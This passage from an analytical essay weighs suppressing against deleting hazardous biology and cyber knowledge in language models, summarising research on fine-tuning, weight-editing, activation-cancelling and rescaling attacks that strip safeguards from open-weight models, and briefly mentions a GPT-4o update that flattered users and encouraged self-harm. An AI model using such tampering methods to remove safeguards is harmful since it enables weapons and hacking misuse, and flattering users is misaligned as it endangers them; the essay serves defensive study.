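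This supports the modest claim that interruption is a useful layer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues more generally that having several layers makes a developer less dependent on any one of them. But the case also shows that behavior trained into a model can weaken from one version to the next while the whole system still looks sound. A developer who relied on a trained trigger would therefore have to test it with the outer layers switched off.

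Safeguards also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of a test with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most models changed little between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. Even at the higher score, the model still failed to answer many harmless prompts. A published result is therefore good evidence only for the safeguards in place on the day of the test.

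Harmless and harmful uses overlap so much in cybersecurity that developers have begun to make finer distinctions. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is allowed to look for weaknesses in source code, which programmers need to do with their own work, but not in compiled programs, where attackers have more to gain. The first of this safeguard's two stages is a probe on the model's activations. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that 5% of tasks on one benchmark triggered the classifiers, down from 42%, with little change in resistance to attack.

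Both companies make exceptions for vetted users. Anthropic has a verification program for security work, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a biology model, lists trust-based access among its safeguards. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to a model that specializes in finding security flaws and working out how to attack them. By then, OpenAI's own researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, its maker, rated as serious. Deleting the knowledge from every model would have prevented this work too.

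The same knowledge makes a miss more harmful. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's cybersecurity safeguards, on a simulated company network that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to breach. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the model broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. An attacker who got past the newer model's safeguards would therefore gain far more, so a miss rate that was acceptable for GPT-5.6 Sol may be too high for GPT-6.2 Astra.

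## What happens when attackers can change the weights

Premise 4 is that the user cannot alter the model, or that the developer applies the defense after any alteration. This is false for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can alter it. Suppression could still protect such models if the trigger took a great deal of work to remove, but RMU's trigger takes very little work to remove.

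### Ten examples

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* provides the clearest measurements. Łucki and colleagues attacked three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. Łucki's team made the second with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely. The third had ordinary refusal training through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply in a pair, in this case the refusal.

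They fine-tuned each version on ten examples from a collection of general biology papers that excludes hazardous topics. They also fine-tuned on five examples of hazardous text and tried two attacks that involve no further training. The unprotected model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology.

| WMDP biology score | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After training on 10 general biology examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
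| After training on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After cancelling directions in the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| After removing 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Training on the ten general examples recovered about 92% of the score lost under RMU, 80% under refusal training and 66% under NPO. It lowered each model's MMLU score by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered completely.

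RMU therefore did worse than ordinary refusal training against an attacker who could train the model. NPO was the most resistant, but it had lowered the model's MMLU score by six points before any attack, compared with one point for RMU.

Nearly all the knowledge behind the model's improvement must already have been in its weights, because ten examples could not have taught it so much. The biology test has 1,273 questions, so a rise from 29.9% to 61.6% means about 400 more correct answers, or 40 per example, and the examples came from papers chosen to exclude the subject. Hu and colleagues' attack with public medical articles supports the same conclusion. It also suggests that a developer can't protect an open model by restricting access to hazardous text, because an attacker may not need any.

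These are only multiple-choice scores on a small model, and a full recovery gives the attacker the original Zephyr-7B, which had limited weapons expertise. But a developer who put the same safeguard on a far more capable model would have little reason to expect it to last longer.

### Why so little training is enough

Undoing a suppression that covers 400 facts can take much less text than teaching a model those facts, because the suppressed model applies roughly the same disturbance to every hazardous question.

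A toy calculation shows the difference between suppressing knowledge and deleting it. Suppose a model rates every wrong answer to a question at 1 and the correct answer at k − s, where k is its knowledge of that question and s is a suppression common to the whole subject. For questions it knows, k is 3; for the others, it is 0. With s = 5, the correct answer to a known question gets 3 − 5 = −2, and the model chooses a wrong one. If an attacker's training lowers s to 1, the correct answer gets 2, and the model answers every known question correctly. If the developer had deleted the knowledge, k would be 0 for every question. Lowering s would not help, and the attacker would have to raise each k separately by training on text about that question.

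No real model contains a single number s, but the last two rows of the table suggest that RMU comes close. Cancelling directions in the activations restored the whole score without any training, which fits Arditi and Chughtai's earlier diagnosis that RMU is mostly shallow. Removing 0.9% of the weights recovered about 70% of the lost score. RMU leaves most of the computation that produces the answers in place and redirects its results, so an attacker only has to reverse the redirection.

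Harmless text probably has this effect because the trigger is too broad, even though the developer trained the model not to derail on such text. The damage to introductory virology already suggested this. In detailed scores that Li and colleagues published for CUT, a close relative of RMU, Zephyr-7B's MMLU virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below guessing. Some general biology papers therefore probably set off part of the derailment. Fine-tuning on those papers rewards the model for predicting their words, and the quickest way to predict them better is to weaken whatever is disturbing the activations.

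If this is right, someone could remove the safeguard by accident. A hospital that downloaded an RMU model and fine-tuned it on biology papers might restore the hazardous knowledge without intending to or noticing. Li and colleagues hoped that unlearning could "clean" models before release, so that later versions would not unintentionally keep such knowledge. The ten-example result makes that doubtful for any model that someone later trains in a neighboring field.

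### Training a model to resist tampering

Several groups have tried to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), by Tamirisa and colleagues. According to Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, TAR simulates an attacker at each stage of training by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples for several steps. It measures how harmful the attacked model has become, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would be less effective. Like RMU, TAR uses a retain loss to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

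In the earlier example of two models with identical outputs, one training step made the first model name the murderer but hardly changed the second. TAR searches for weights like the second model's, so that an attacker's training steps have little effect.

The same example shows why this may only delay an attacker. Each step makes both of the second model's weights a little larger, so the next step has more effect. If the attacker keeps the same step size, the second model gets halfway to naming the murderer after about 300 steps. That is a large improvement on one step, but someone with a computer could still run them all in an afternoon.

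A method called SEAM tries to train the model so that any change that makes it more harmful also makes it worse at everything else. The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Suppose the gradient of the harmful-task loss is (1, 0) and that of the ordinary-task loss is (−0.8, 0.6). An attacker who moves the weights by (−0.1, 0) lowers the harmful-task loss by 0.1, but also raises the ordinary-task loss by (−0.8) × (−0.1) = 0.08. The resulting model complies with harmful requests but is less capable of carrying them out.

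### How the resistant models fared

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) survey tests of defenses against harmful fine-tuning in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Developers often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples or steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defense, the best withstand only several hundred steps, and ordinary unlearning methods fail within dozens. Methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to cause a considerable loss of general knowledge and fluency in the model.

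The two sets of figures differ for much the same reason that static and adaptive jailbreak tests give different results. A defender who simulates certain attacks during training and then tests against similar ones will get a good result. Casper and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues' finding that results depend heavily on how the attacker sets up the training run, and that a model which resists some forms of tampering can fail against others. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Che and colleagues found that eight methods for removing capabilities, including RMU, were all vulnerable to existing attacks, though to varying degrees.

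*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, generally running 40 variants of each attack on each model. An automated judge rated the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing its reply was. The study counted a variant only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This condition matters for misuse because tampering can produce a model that agrees to everything but knows very little. When the study dropped the condition, the version of one model that the judge rated most harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

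Every model had at least one attack that brought its harmfulness above 0.74. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which the original researchers had added defenses, including rerouting and TAR. The results for the undefended model and two of the defended ones were:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmfulness after the worst attack | Average over malicious attacks | MMLU-Pro before any attack |
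|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 0.88 | 0.85 | about 0.45 |
| CRL, an extension of circuit breaking | 0.87 | 0.85 | about 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | not stated | about 0.18 |

TAR helped somewhat, but it lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than most developers would accept. Eight points of that loss came from answers that didn't follow the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Since the judge also rates the quality of a reply, part of TAR's lower harmfulness may reflect a less capable model.

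Hossain and colleagues name only CRL and TAR as showing partial improvements, so plain rerouting evidently gave little or no protection. Casper and colleagues report a similar finding by O'Brien and colleagues, that circuit breaking effectively defended a model as released but did not survive tampering. These findings don't contradict the circuit-breaker paper's results, which concerned prompts and attacks on the model's internals that left the weights unchanged.

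The comparison measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether it still has specialist knowledge, so it provides little evidence about RMU. It is also limited mostly to models with eight billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may be no safer, since 64 harmful examples brought the undefended Llama-3-70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version under the same kind of attack.

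### Attacks without any training

TAR and SEAM prepare a model for an attacker who fine-tunes it. Kuo and colleagues instead tested two well-known attacks that don't involve fine-tuning. One edits the weights directly to disable refusal, and the other controls how the reply begins. Neither requires computing gradients, so both take less compute than fine-tuning and are probably the first thing many attackers would try.

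Editing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SEAM raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 2% to 73% on one benchmark, from 0% to 96% on another, and from 1% to 93% on HarmBench. TAR did better, with rates rising from 5% to 26% on the first benchmark and from 4% to 62% on the second. Its HarmBench result is unclear, because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same attack, and the TAR model complied with 29% of the requests before any attack.

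These rates favor the attacker, since a request counted as successful if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it. But ten versions, chosen by trying them on separate requests, achieved on average about 85% of the success rate of all 96.

Kuo and colleagues' explanation also applies to derailment. A model acquires its harmful knowledge during its original training, so an attacker often needs only to remove whatever keeps the model from using it. A safeguard against learning harmful behavior does not help much if the model has already learned it. Kuo and colleagues also trained a model against the editing attack, which reduced the success of their attacks by only 10% to 20%. They did not test RMU or rerouting, but both leave the knowledge in the weights, and Arditi and Chughtai's repair of the RMU model also required no training.

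### What an attack costs

Even a defense that survived thousands of training steps might not stop many people. Casper and colleagues point out that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether finding suitable training data would slow attackers down. For suppressed knowledge, the general biology papers that Łucki used and the medical articles that Hu used suggest that it often would not.

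Attackers also need to remove an open model's safeguards only once, because whoever does it can post the altered copy for everyone else to download. Most would-be attackers therefore need neither the skill nor the tens of dollars to do it themselves. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. With a closed model, the developer can make each attacker spend weeks opening accounts and searching for prompts.

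Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer make the quick repairs on which the earlier safety case depends. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this for its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

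### Fine-tuning through the developer's service

Customers who fine-tune a closed model can weaken its safeguards in the same ways, even though they never hold the weights. Developers can screen the training data, but Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can design data that passes the screening and still makes the model harmful. Customers can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. In *TamperBench*, even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

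The WMDP paper proposes applying unlearning after the customer's training, which is a good defense against the ten-example attack. Even if the attacker completely restores the hazardous knowledge, the provider then suppresses it again, and the attacker cannot train the model afterwards.

The customer is then back to writing prompts, so this order of events supports premise 4 but not premise 3. The prompts that worked against RMU and rerouting may also work against the customized model. The customer may also have changed what the trigger has to recognize. The provider trains the trigger on standard hazardous text, but a malicious customer could have taught the model new material or an unusual way of expressing the old material. Li and colleagues' experiments start from ordinary models, not ones prepared by a malicious customer, so they don't measure how well the second round of training would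 work in that case.

Applying the defense last also burdens honest customers, because the provider has to run and test it for every customized model. Rerouting an 8B model took 20 minutes on one chip, so the training is practical at that size, but checking each result for gaps and side effects could take much longer.

The loss of neighboring knowledge is a bigger problem. On Yi-34B, CUT lowered the overall MMLU score by only four points, from 72.9% to 69.0%, but the virology score fell from 56.6% to 27.7% and the computer security score from 84.0% to 46.0%. A law firm might not notice the difference, but a company that had just paid to fine-tune a model for diagnosing infections or securing networks could lose much of the ability it had paid for.

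The retain loss does not automatically prevent this, since it preserves the model's behavior only on the texts the provider includes. To protect a customer's new skill, the provider would have to add some of the customer's own data. A malicious customer could use this to make the provider preserve the knowledge it means to suppress. Even if the customer were an honest virology company, its data would resemble the hazardous text so closely that the retain loss and the forget loss would work against each other. Li and colleagues found that related retain text made RMU less effective.

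They also suggest an exception for vetted users. This would solve the virology company's problem, but the safeguard against misuse by those customers would then be vetting instead of suppression.

Training for tamper resistance may be worth more in a model that customers fine-tune through a provider than in an open model, because the provider can limit how much a customer trains and how much harmful data gets through, while the publisher of an open model cannot. Hossain and colleagues tested a weakened attack with at most 64 steps, in which harmful examples made up 2% of the data. With tuned settings, a defense called Booster reduced harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength version of the attack, no setting of either defense they tuned kept harmfulness below 0.82.

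### The defenders' concession

Defenders of RMU can reply that Li and colleagues had already reported this weakness in open models. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* also acknowledges that RMU assumes an attacker without access to the weights.

This is a fair defense of the paper. Showing that RMU fails on open models doesn't refute a claim its inventors made about closed ones. The critics' results are still useful, because a warning that fine-tuning can restore knowledge doesn't specify whether it takes ten examples or a million. If it took a million, suppression would be a useful obstacle even in an open model.

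The concession applies to closed models whose weights are stolen as well as to models that developers choose to publish, because a stolen copy has only the safeguards trained into it. The evidence on RMU suggests that fine-tuning on ten examples would undo most of that protection.

Theft matters most for a developer whose other safeguards are good. In the earlier example of ten attackers a year, the unprotected model added about 0.9 successful attacks a year and the protected one 0.09. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a thief steals the weights, strips the safeguards and shares the model with all ten attackers from the start. That adds 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, expected successes a year, half as many as the protected model adds without a theft. If the developer improved the safeguards tenfold, theft would account for most of the remaining risk.

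The 5% figure is invented, and a thief would also need the hardware to run a very large model. But the calculation shows that relying on interruption in a closed model also means relying on the developer to keep the weights secure. Knowledge that was never in the weights cannot be stolen with them, so the risk of theft is a reason to prefer deletion even for a model the developer never intends to publish.

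### Open models a few months behind

The concession matters more because open models are not far weaker than closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap on Epoch AI's general capability index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

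Open models may lag behind closed ones by a different amount in a particular dangerous ability than on a general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If the lag stayed the same, an open model with cybersecurity abilities like those of GPT-6.2, from November 2026, would appear in about May or June 2027. The open model's developer might not release the weights, or the lag might grow, so this is only a rough estimate of how long a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability out of general reach.

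An attacker will normally use the least protected model that can do the job. Once an open model can do it, a trigger in a closed model prevents very little, however reliable it is. The trigger is useful mainly for tasks that only the newest closed models can do, during the months before open models catch up. Software companies can use those months to find and repair flaws before attackers get comparable help, as Mozilla could with the flaws that OpenAI's researchers found in Firefox.

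The short lag limits what any safeguard on a closed model can achieve, so it doesn't favor deletion over suppression there, though critics sometimes treat it as an argument for deletion. Even if a developer had removed all dangerous knowledge from GPT-6.2, the attacker would still turn to the open model a few months later. Theft, by contrast, is a problem for suppression in particular. The choice between suppression and deletion matters most to developers of open models, who can't rely on filters or account controls and can't recall a model after releasing it.

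## Whether true deletion would protect better

Suppression does badly when attackers can change the weights, but this favors deletion only if deletion does better against the same attackers. That is hard to test by deleting knowledge from a trained model, because nobody can be sure that the deletion worked. The closest substitute for true deletion is a model that was never trained on the dangerous material.

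### Models trained without the material

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models from scratch. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens from a mixture with more specialized and instructional text.

The filter has two stages. The first is a word search, using key terms that a language model picked out from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's collection of hazardous biology text. It flags any training document that contains at least two of these terms, which leaves about 92% of the web documents unflagged. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, selects which flagged documents to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model.

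The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged, which came to 8.42% of the web text and 9.36% of the later mixture. A weaker version filtered the web text the same way but used both the word search and the classifier on the later mixture, removing 4.96% of it. Both versions therefore used only the word search on most of the training text.

O'Brien and colleagues compared these models with an unfiltered one and with copies of it protected by circuit breaking. They added latent adversarial training to some of the copies, which disturbs a model's activations to bring out unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them.

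The researchers also had to fix the WMDP biology test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second test, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but the circuit-breaking models scored lower still. So before anyone tampered with the weights, deletion had no clear advantage over suppression.

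The advantage appeared under fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on the hazardous collection for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The attack requires the weights, the hazardous text and about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much training as the suppression methods did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. The unchanged scores are what the earlier toy calculation predicts for deleted knowledge.

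O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large amount, since someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They expect the training data to be the main obstacle. WMDP was expensive to create, and they think truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But as with suppression, only the first attacker has to do this work.

The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP biology, so there was less knowledge to keep out than in a leading model. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the science left in its training data. The researchers tried to strengthen the protection by adding training documents with false information about the hazardous subjects, but this gave no convincing improvement and often raised the scores it was meant to lower.

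### Dangerous text in the prompt

A model without dangerous knowledge can still use such knowledge when the prompt supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers in the hazardous collection. They asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, because its trigger responds to hazardous content from either the weights or the prompt.

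The two models in the earlier thought experiment gave identical answers by construction, but real models differ when a user pastes in a dangerous document or lets the model search the web. The suppressed model is then safer, because suppression can protect against harmful information that comes from outside the model and deletion cannot.

It's unclear how much this matters in practice. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the document can also read it without the model. The experiment's task, answering a question from a single abstract, is also easy. A model would probably add more by helping an untrained person combine dozens of papers, but the experiment did not measure this.

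Filtering and circuit breaking worked better together than either did alone against several attacks, including prompts that contained 16 worked examples. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then put the relevant text in the prompt. The fine-tuning disables the circuit breaker's trigger, and the prompt supplies the knowledge that filtering kept out of the model. Since this attack requires training the model, the combination could still protect a closed model whose users can only write prompts and upload documents.

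### Whether missing knowledge means slow learning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute what the fine-tuning results show. In the preprint *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they argue that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it almost immediately.

Their simplest example is a model with one weight, a. The input X is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is X itself, and the model outputs a·X. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it outputs 0 for every input and reveals nothing about the answer. An attacker who trains it on correct examples minimizes this loss:

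loss = ½(a − 1)²

At a = 0 the slope of the loss is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right. A weight that no one ever trained on the task would also be 0, so the developer need not have hidden anything. This counterexample refutes the general claim that a model without the information must be slow to acquire it.

Learning speed also depends on the particular weights a model has, even when different weights would produce the same answers. In the part of each layer called attention, the model multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys to decide which earlier tokens to use. If someone multiplies all the query weights by 8 and divides all the key weights by 8, every product and every answer stays the same, but the model learns at a different speed.

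Suppose a query weight is 2, a key weight is 3, and training is meant to raise their product. The standard rule changes each weight in proportion to the other, so a step size of 0.01 raises the product by about 0.13. Rescaling the weights to 16 and 0.375 leaves their product at 6, but the same step size now raises it by about 2.56, roughly twenty times as much. Anyone who has the weights can rescale them in a single pass, without data or training.

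Rosati and colleagues applied this to the unfiltered model and the most strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned each on 1,172 WMDP biology questions for 293 updates, repeated every run three times, and tested the results on 100 other questions:

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
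| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had seen all the dangerous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* comes simply from how the weights happened to be written.

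This conclusion goes further than three short runs per model can support. On the questions outside the training set, the filtered model was still six points behind. With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five points, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. The comparison was also uneven, because Rosati and colleagues applied the speed-up only to the filtered model. An attacker could speed up both, and the gap might then widen again. Rosati and colleagues used plain gradient descent and note that other training rules need a separate analysis.

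They also trained and tested on the full WMDP biology set, including the questions that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped as too easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on that set, about the same as the filtered model after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from the model learning patterns in how the test is written.

The mathematical result does not depend on these runs. The slowed unfiltered model is also evidence that slow learning does not prove that knowledge is absent, since that model has the knowledge and was still made to learn slowly. In a smaller test, Rosati and colleagues trained a tiny model to forget two categories of news article and then rescaled it. The number of steps needed to recover the categories fell from 280 to 25, though they ran this comparison only once.

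A model can also learn facts it never knew after a developer has trained it to suppress the subject. Li and colleagues, in their work on gradient sealing, took a model that had never seen certain facts about invented authors and applied RMU to related facts. They then fine-tuned the model on the missing facts, and a measure of how readily it reproduced them rose from 0.032 to 0.257.

In all of these attacks on models without the knowledge, the attacker supplied training material from the missing subject. The one-weight model learns in a single step because its training example contains the answer. By contrast, an attacker who restored an RMU model's knowledge with ten general biology papers did not need to have the answers. Deletion therefore forces an attacker to get the missing knowledge from somewhere else, which is a serious obstacle for someone who wanted the model because they lacked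 that knowledge. It does not guarantee that the attacker will need many training steps.

### Deleting knowledge after training

Filtering training data doesn't help a developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, try to remove individual facts from a finished model. They think earlier methods fail because those methods damage general features that harmful and harmless knowledge share, which an attacker can repair by training the model on harmless text. *RepSelect*, a later paper on unlearning, gives much the same explanation.

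For example, they estimate that training a small model to forget that Paris is the capital of France weakens its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as much. To see why, suppose the activation for the Paris sentence is (10, 1, 0) and the one for the Madrid sentence is (10, 0, 1), where the 10 represents what the sentences have in common, such as being about capitals. A weight change based on the Paris activation affects another sentence in proportion to the overlap between the two activations. The overlap of Paris with itself is 10² + 1² = 101, and its overlap with Madrid is 10² = 100, so the Madrid fact is weakened 99% as much. If the developer first sets the shared component to zero, the activations become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which don't overlap, so the change affects only Paris.

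CIR finds the shared components of the activations by looking for the directions in which they vary most across the training texts, and removes them before computing each change to the weights. It does the same for the gradients. Its loss is close to the one in circuit breaking and pushes the output of certain parts of each layer away from its original direction. The main difference is therefore how precisely the training is targeted, which suggests that a derailment loss can sometimes remove knowledge if it leaves everything else unchanged.

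Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on some of the facts for 100 passes and measured its accuracy on the others. Such an attack requires the model's weights and a set of related facts. They stopped CIR when the model's loss on ordinary text rose by 0.1%. Circuit breaking achieved almost nothing within that limit, so they allowed a 3% rise for that method.

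*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* reports that CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best competing method in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. A conference abstract of the paper gives 30 times and 6 times. These ratios are unstable because the competing methods lowered accuracy so little. If CIR lowered it by 24 points, for example, the ratio would be 80 against a competitor that lowered it by 0.3 points and 30 against one that lowered it by 0.8. The size of the ratio therefore means little, but CIR lowered accuracy more than the best competing method in both versions.

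In 50 unlearning runs of different lengths, what the model lost before its general performance had dropped by 0.1% mostly stayed lost after fine-tuning. An attack could usually restore what it lost after that point. If this holds for other models, a developer could treat a drop in general performance as a warning that unlearning has started to suppress knowledge instead of removing it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, take a different approach using distillation, which means training a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Their first experiment resembled the thought experiment about two models with the same answers. They trained a small model on English only, then trained two students to imitate it. One student started as a model already trained on both English and Korean, and the other started with random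 weights. Both students learned to produce almost the same outputs as the English-only teacher.

When Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three on Korean, the student that had once known the language recovered it quickly. The other student learned it about as slowly as the teacher. This result is the best direct evidence that models can give identical answers and still differ in their weights.

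The result also suggests a way to delete knowledge. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, which only suppresses the knowledge, and then distills the suppressed model (the teacher) into a student with random initial weights. The teacher's outputs on the unwanted subject contain little useful information, so the student doesn't learn the subject, and it has no earlier knowledge to recover. Students made this way were much harder to retrain on the subject than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as hard as models that had never seen the material. How well this works depends on the initial suppression. In an arithmetic test, distillation worked less well after RMU than after another method, and RMU had left the teacher with more of the unwanted ability and less of the wanted one.

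Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model, by shrinking every weight and adding random noise, and then repairing it by distillation. More damage makes the unwanted knowledge harder to recover, but the repair takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted retraining about as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation.

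The results on WMDP were weaker. After damage and repair, a model with two billion parameters resisted relearning better, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. That's plausible, but they did not test it with a longer repair.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a co-author's later personal account, argues that robustly removing an ability from a finished model with little compute is probably impossible, because removal means rebuilding much of the structure that supports the ability. It also accepts that suppression may be enough for some threats, which is close to the limited claim made for closed models.

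CIR takes little compute and held up against fine-tuning, but it may not be a counterexample because the two sets of experiments removed different things. Sondej and Yang removed a few hundred short facts, while Lee and colleagues removed a language and two kinds of arithmetic. It may take little compute to remove short facts but much more to remove a language or arithmetic.

### Facts and skills

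Isolated facts are the easiest to delete, because a model that lacks one usually has no way to work it out. It can't deduce the name of the murderer in a novel it hasn't read or the result of an unpublished experiment. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post by Roger, argues that deleting memorized facts would remove the part of the bioweapons concern that depends on memorization.

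A capable model can rebuild many skills from others. Lee and colleagues made small models that could add and subtract but not multiply or divide, and these models relearned the missing skills slowly. But a larger model that writes out its reasoning could work out 6 times 7 by adding seven sixes, so deleting multiplication from it would accomplish little unless the developer deleted addition as well. The same problem arises with finding flaws in software, which depends on understanding programs. Roger suggests that a developer could sometimes remove a skill by removing the facts behind it, such as the syntax of a programming language, but then the model couldn't provide those facts to honest programmers either.

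The tests of CIR provide almost no evidence about skills. The test questions came from a set that already excluded skill-based ones, and Sondej and Yang also left out any with an answer of 60 characters or more. Even a single fact may have to be deleted several times. Sondej and Yang estimate that training a model to forget the Paris fact in English affects the Portuguese version only 4% as strongly and the Russian version 16% as strongly. These figures are for ordinary unlearning, without CIR's corrections, but they suggest that a developer would have to repeat the work in each language an attacker might use.

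Tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse, are even harder to delete. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which other researchers filtered toxic text out of the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this is because precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. This fits the results of both kinds of experiment. Deletion is therefore a realistic alternative for specialist biology, where suppression is also easiest to justify, but much less so for harassment or hacking.

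*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* is similarly cautious. It argues that unlearning cannot be a complete solution, particularly because some knowledge in fields such as cybersecurity and biology has both good and bad uses.

### What deletion costs

The methods differ greatly in price and in what they take from honest users:

| Method | Computation | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
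| Rerouting | 20 minutes on one chip for an 8B model | More wrongly interrupted conversations |
| CIR | Under 3 seconds on one chip per fact | Little measured loss on general text |
| Distillation after damage | 60% to 80% of retraining at the strongest setting | MMLU 4.88% lower in a cheaper WMDP test |
| Filtering before training | Under 1% extra | Loss of 8% to 9% of training documents |

CIR takes about 2.2 seconds per biology fact, so removing 100,000 facts would take around 62 hours on one chip if the time grew in proportion. That is little computation. Sondej and Yang expect the main difficulty to be the list of facts, which specialists would have to write and which would be dangerous to publish. They also don't know whether the damage stays small when a developer removes thousands of times as many facts.

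Filtering takes little extra effort only if the developer decides on it before training. If a new danger emerges later, the developer has to retrain the model or settle for another method, whereas they can repeat rerouting in an afternoon.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology, and little loss in high-school and college biology. But they left virology and medical genetics out of the comparison because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. An honest user would be most likely to notice a difference there. The word search is also imprecise. It flagged 9.36% of the documents in the later training mixture, and the classifier then cleared nearly half of these as acceptable, leaving 4.96% to be removed. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they expect better classifiers to reduce unnecessary removals.

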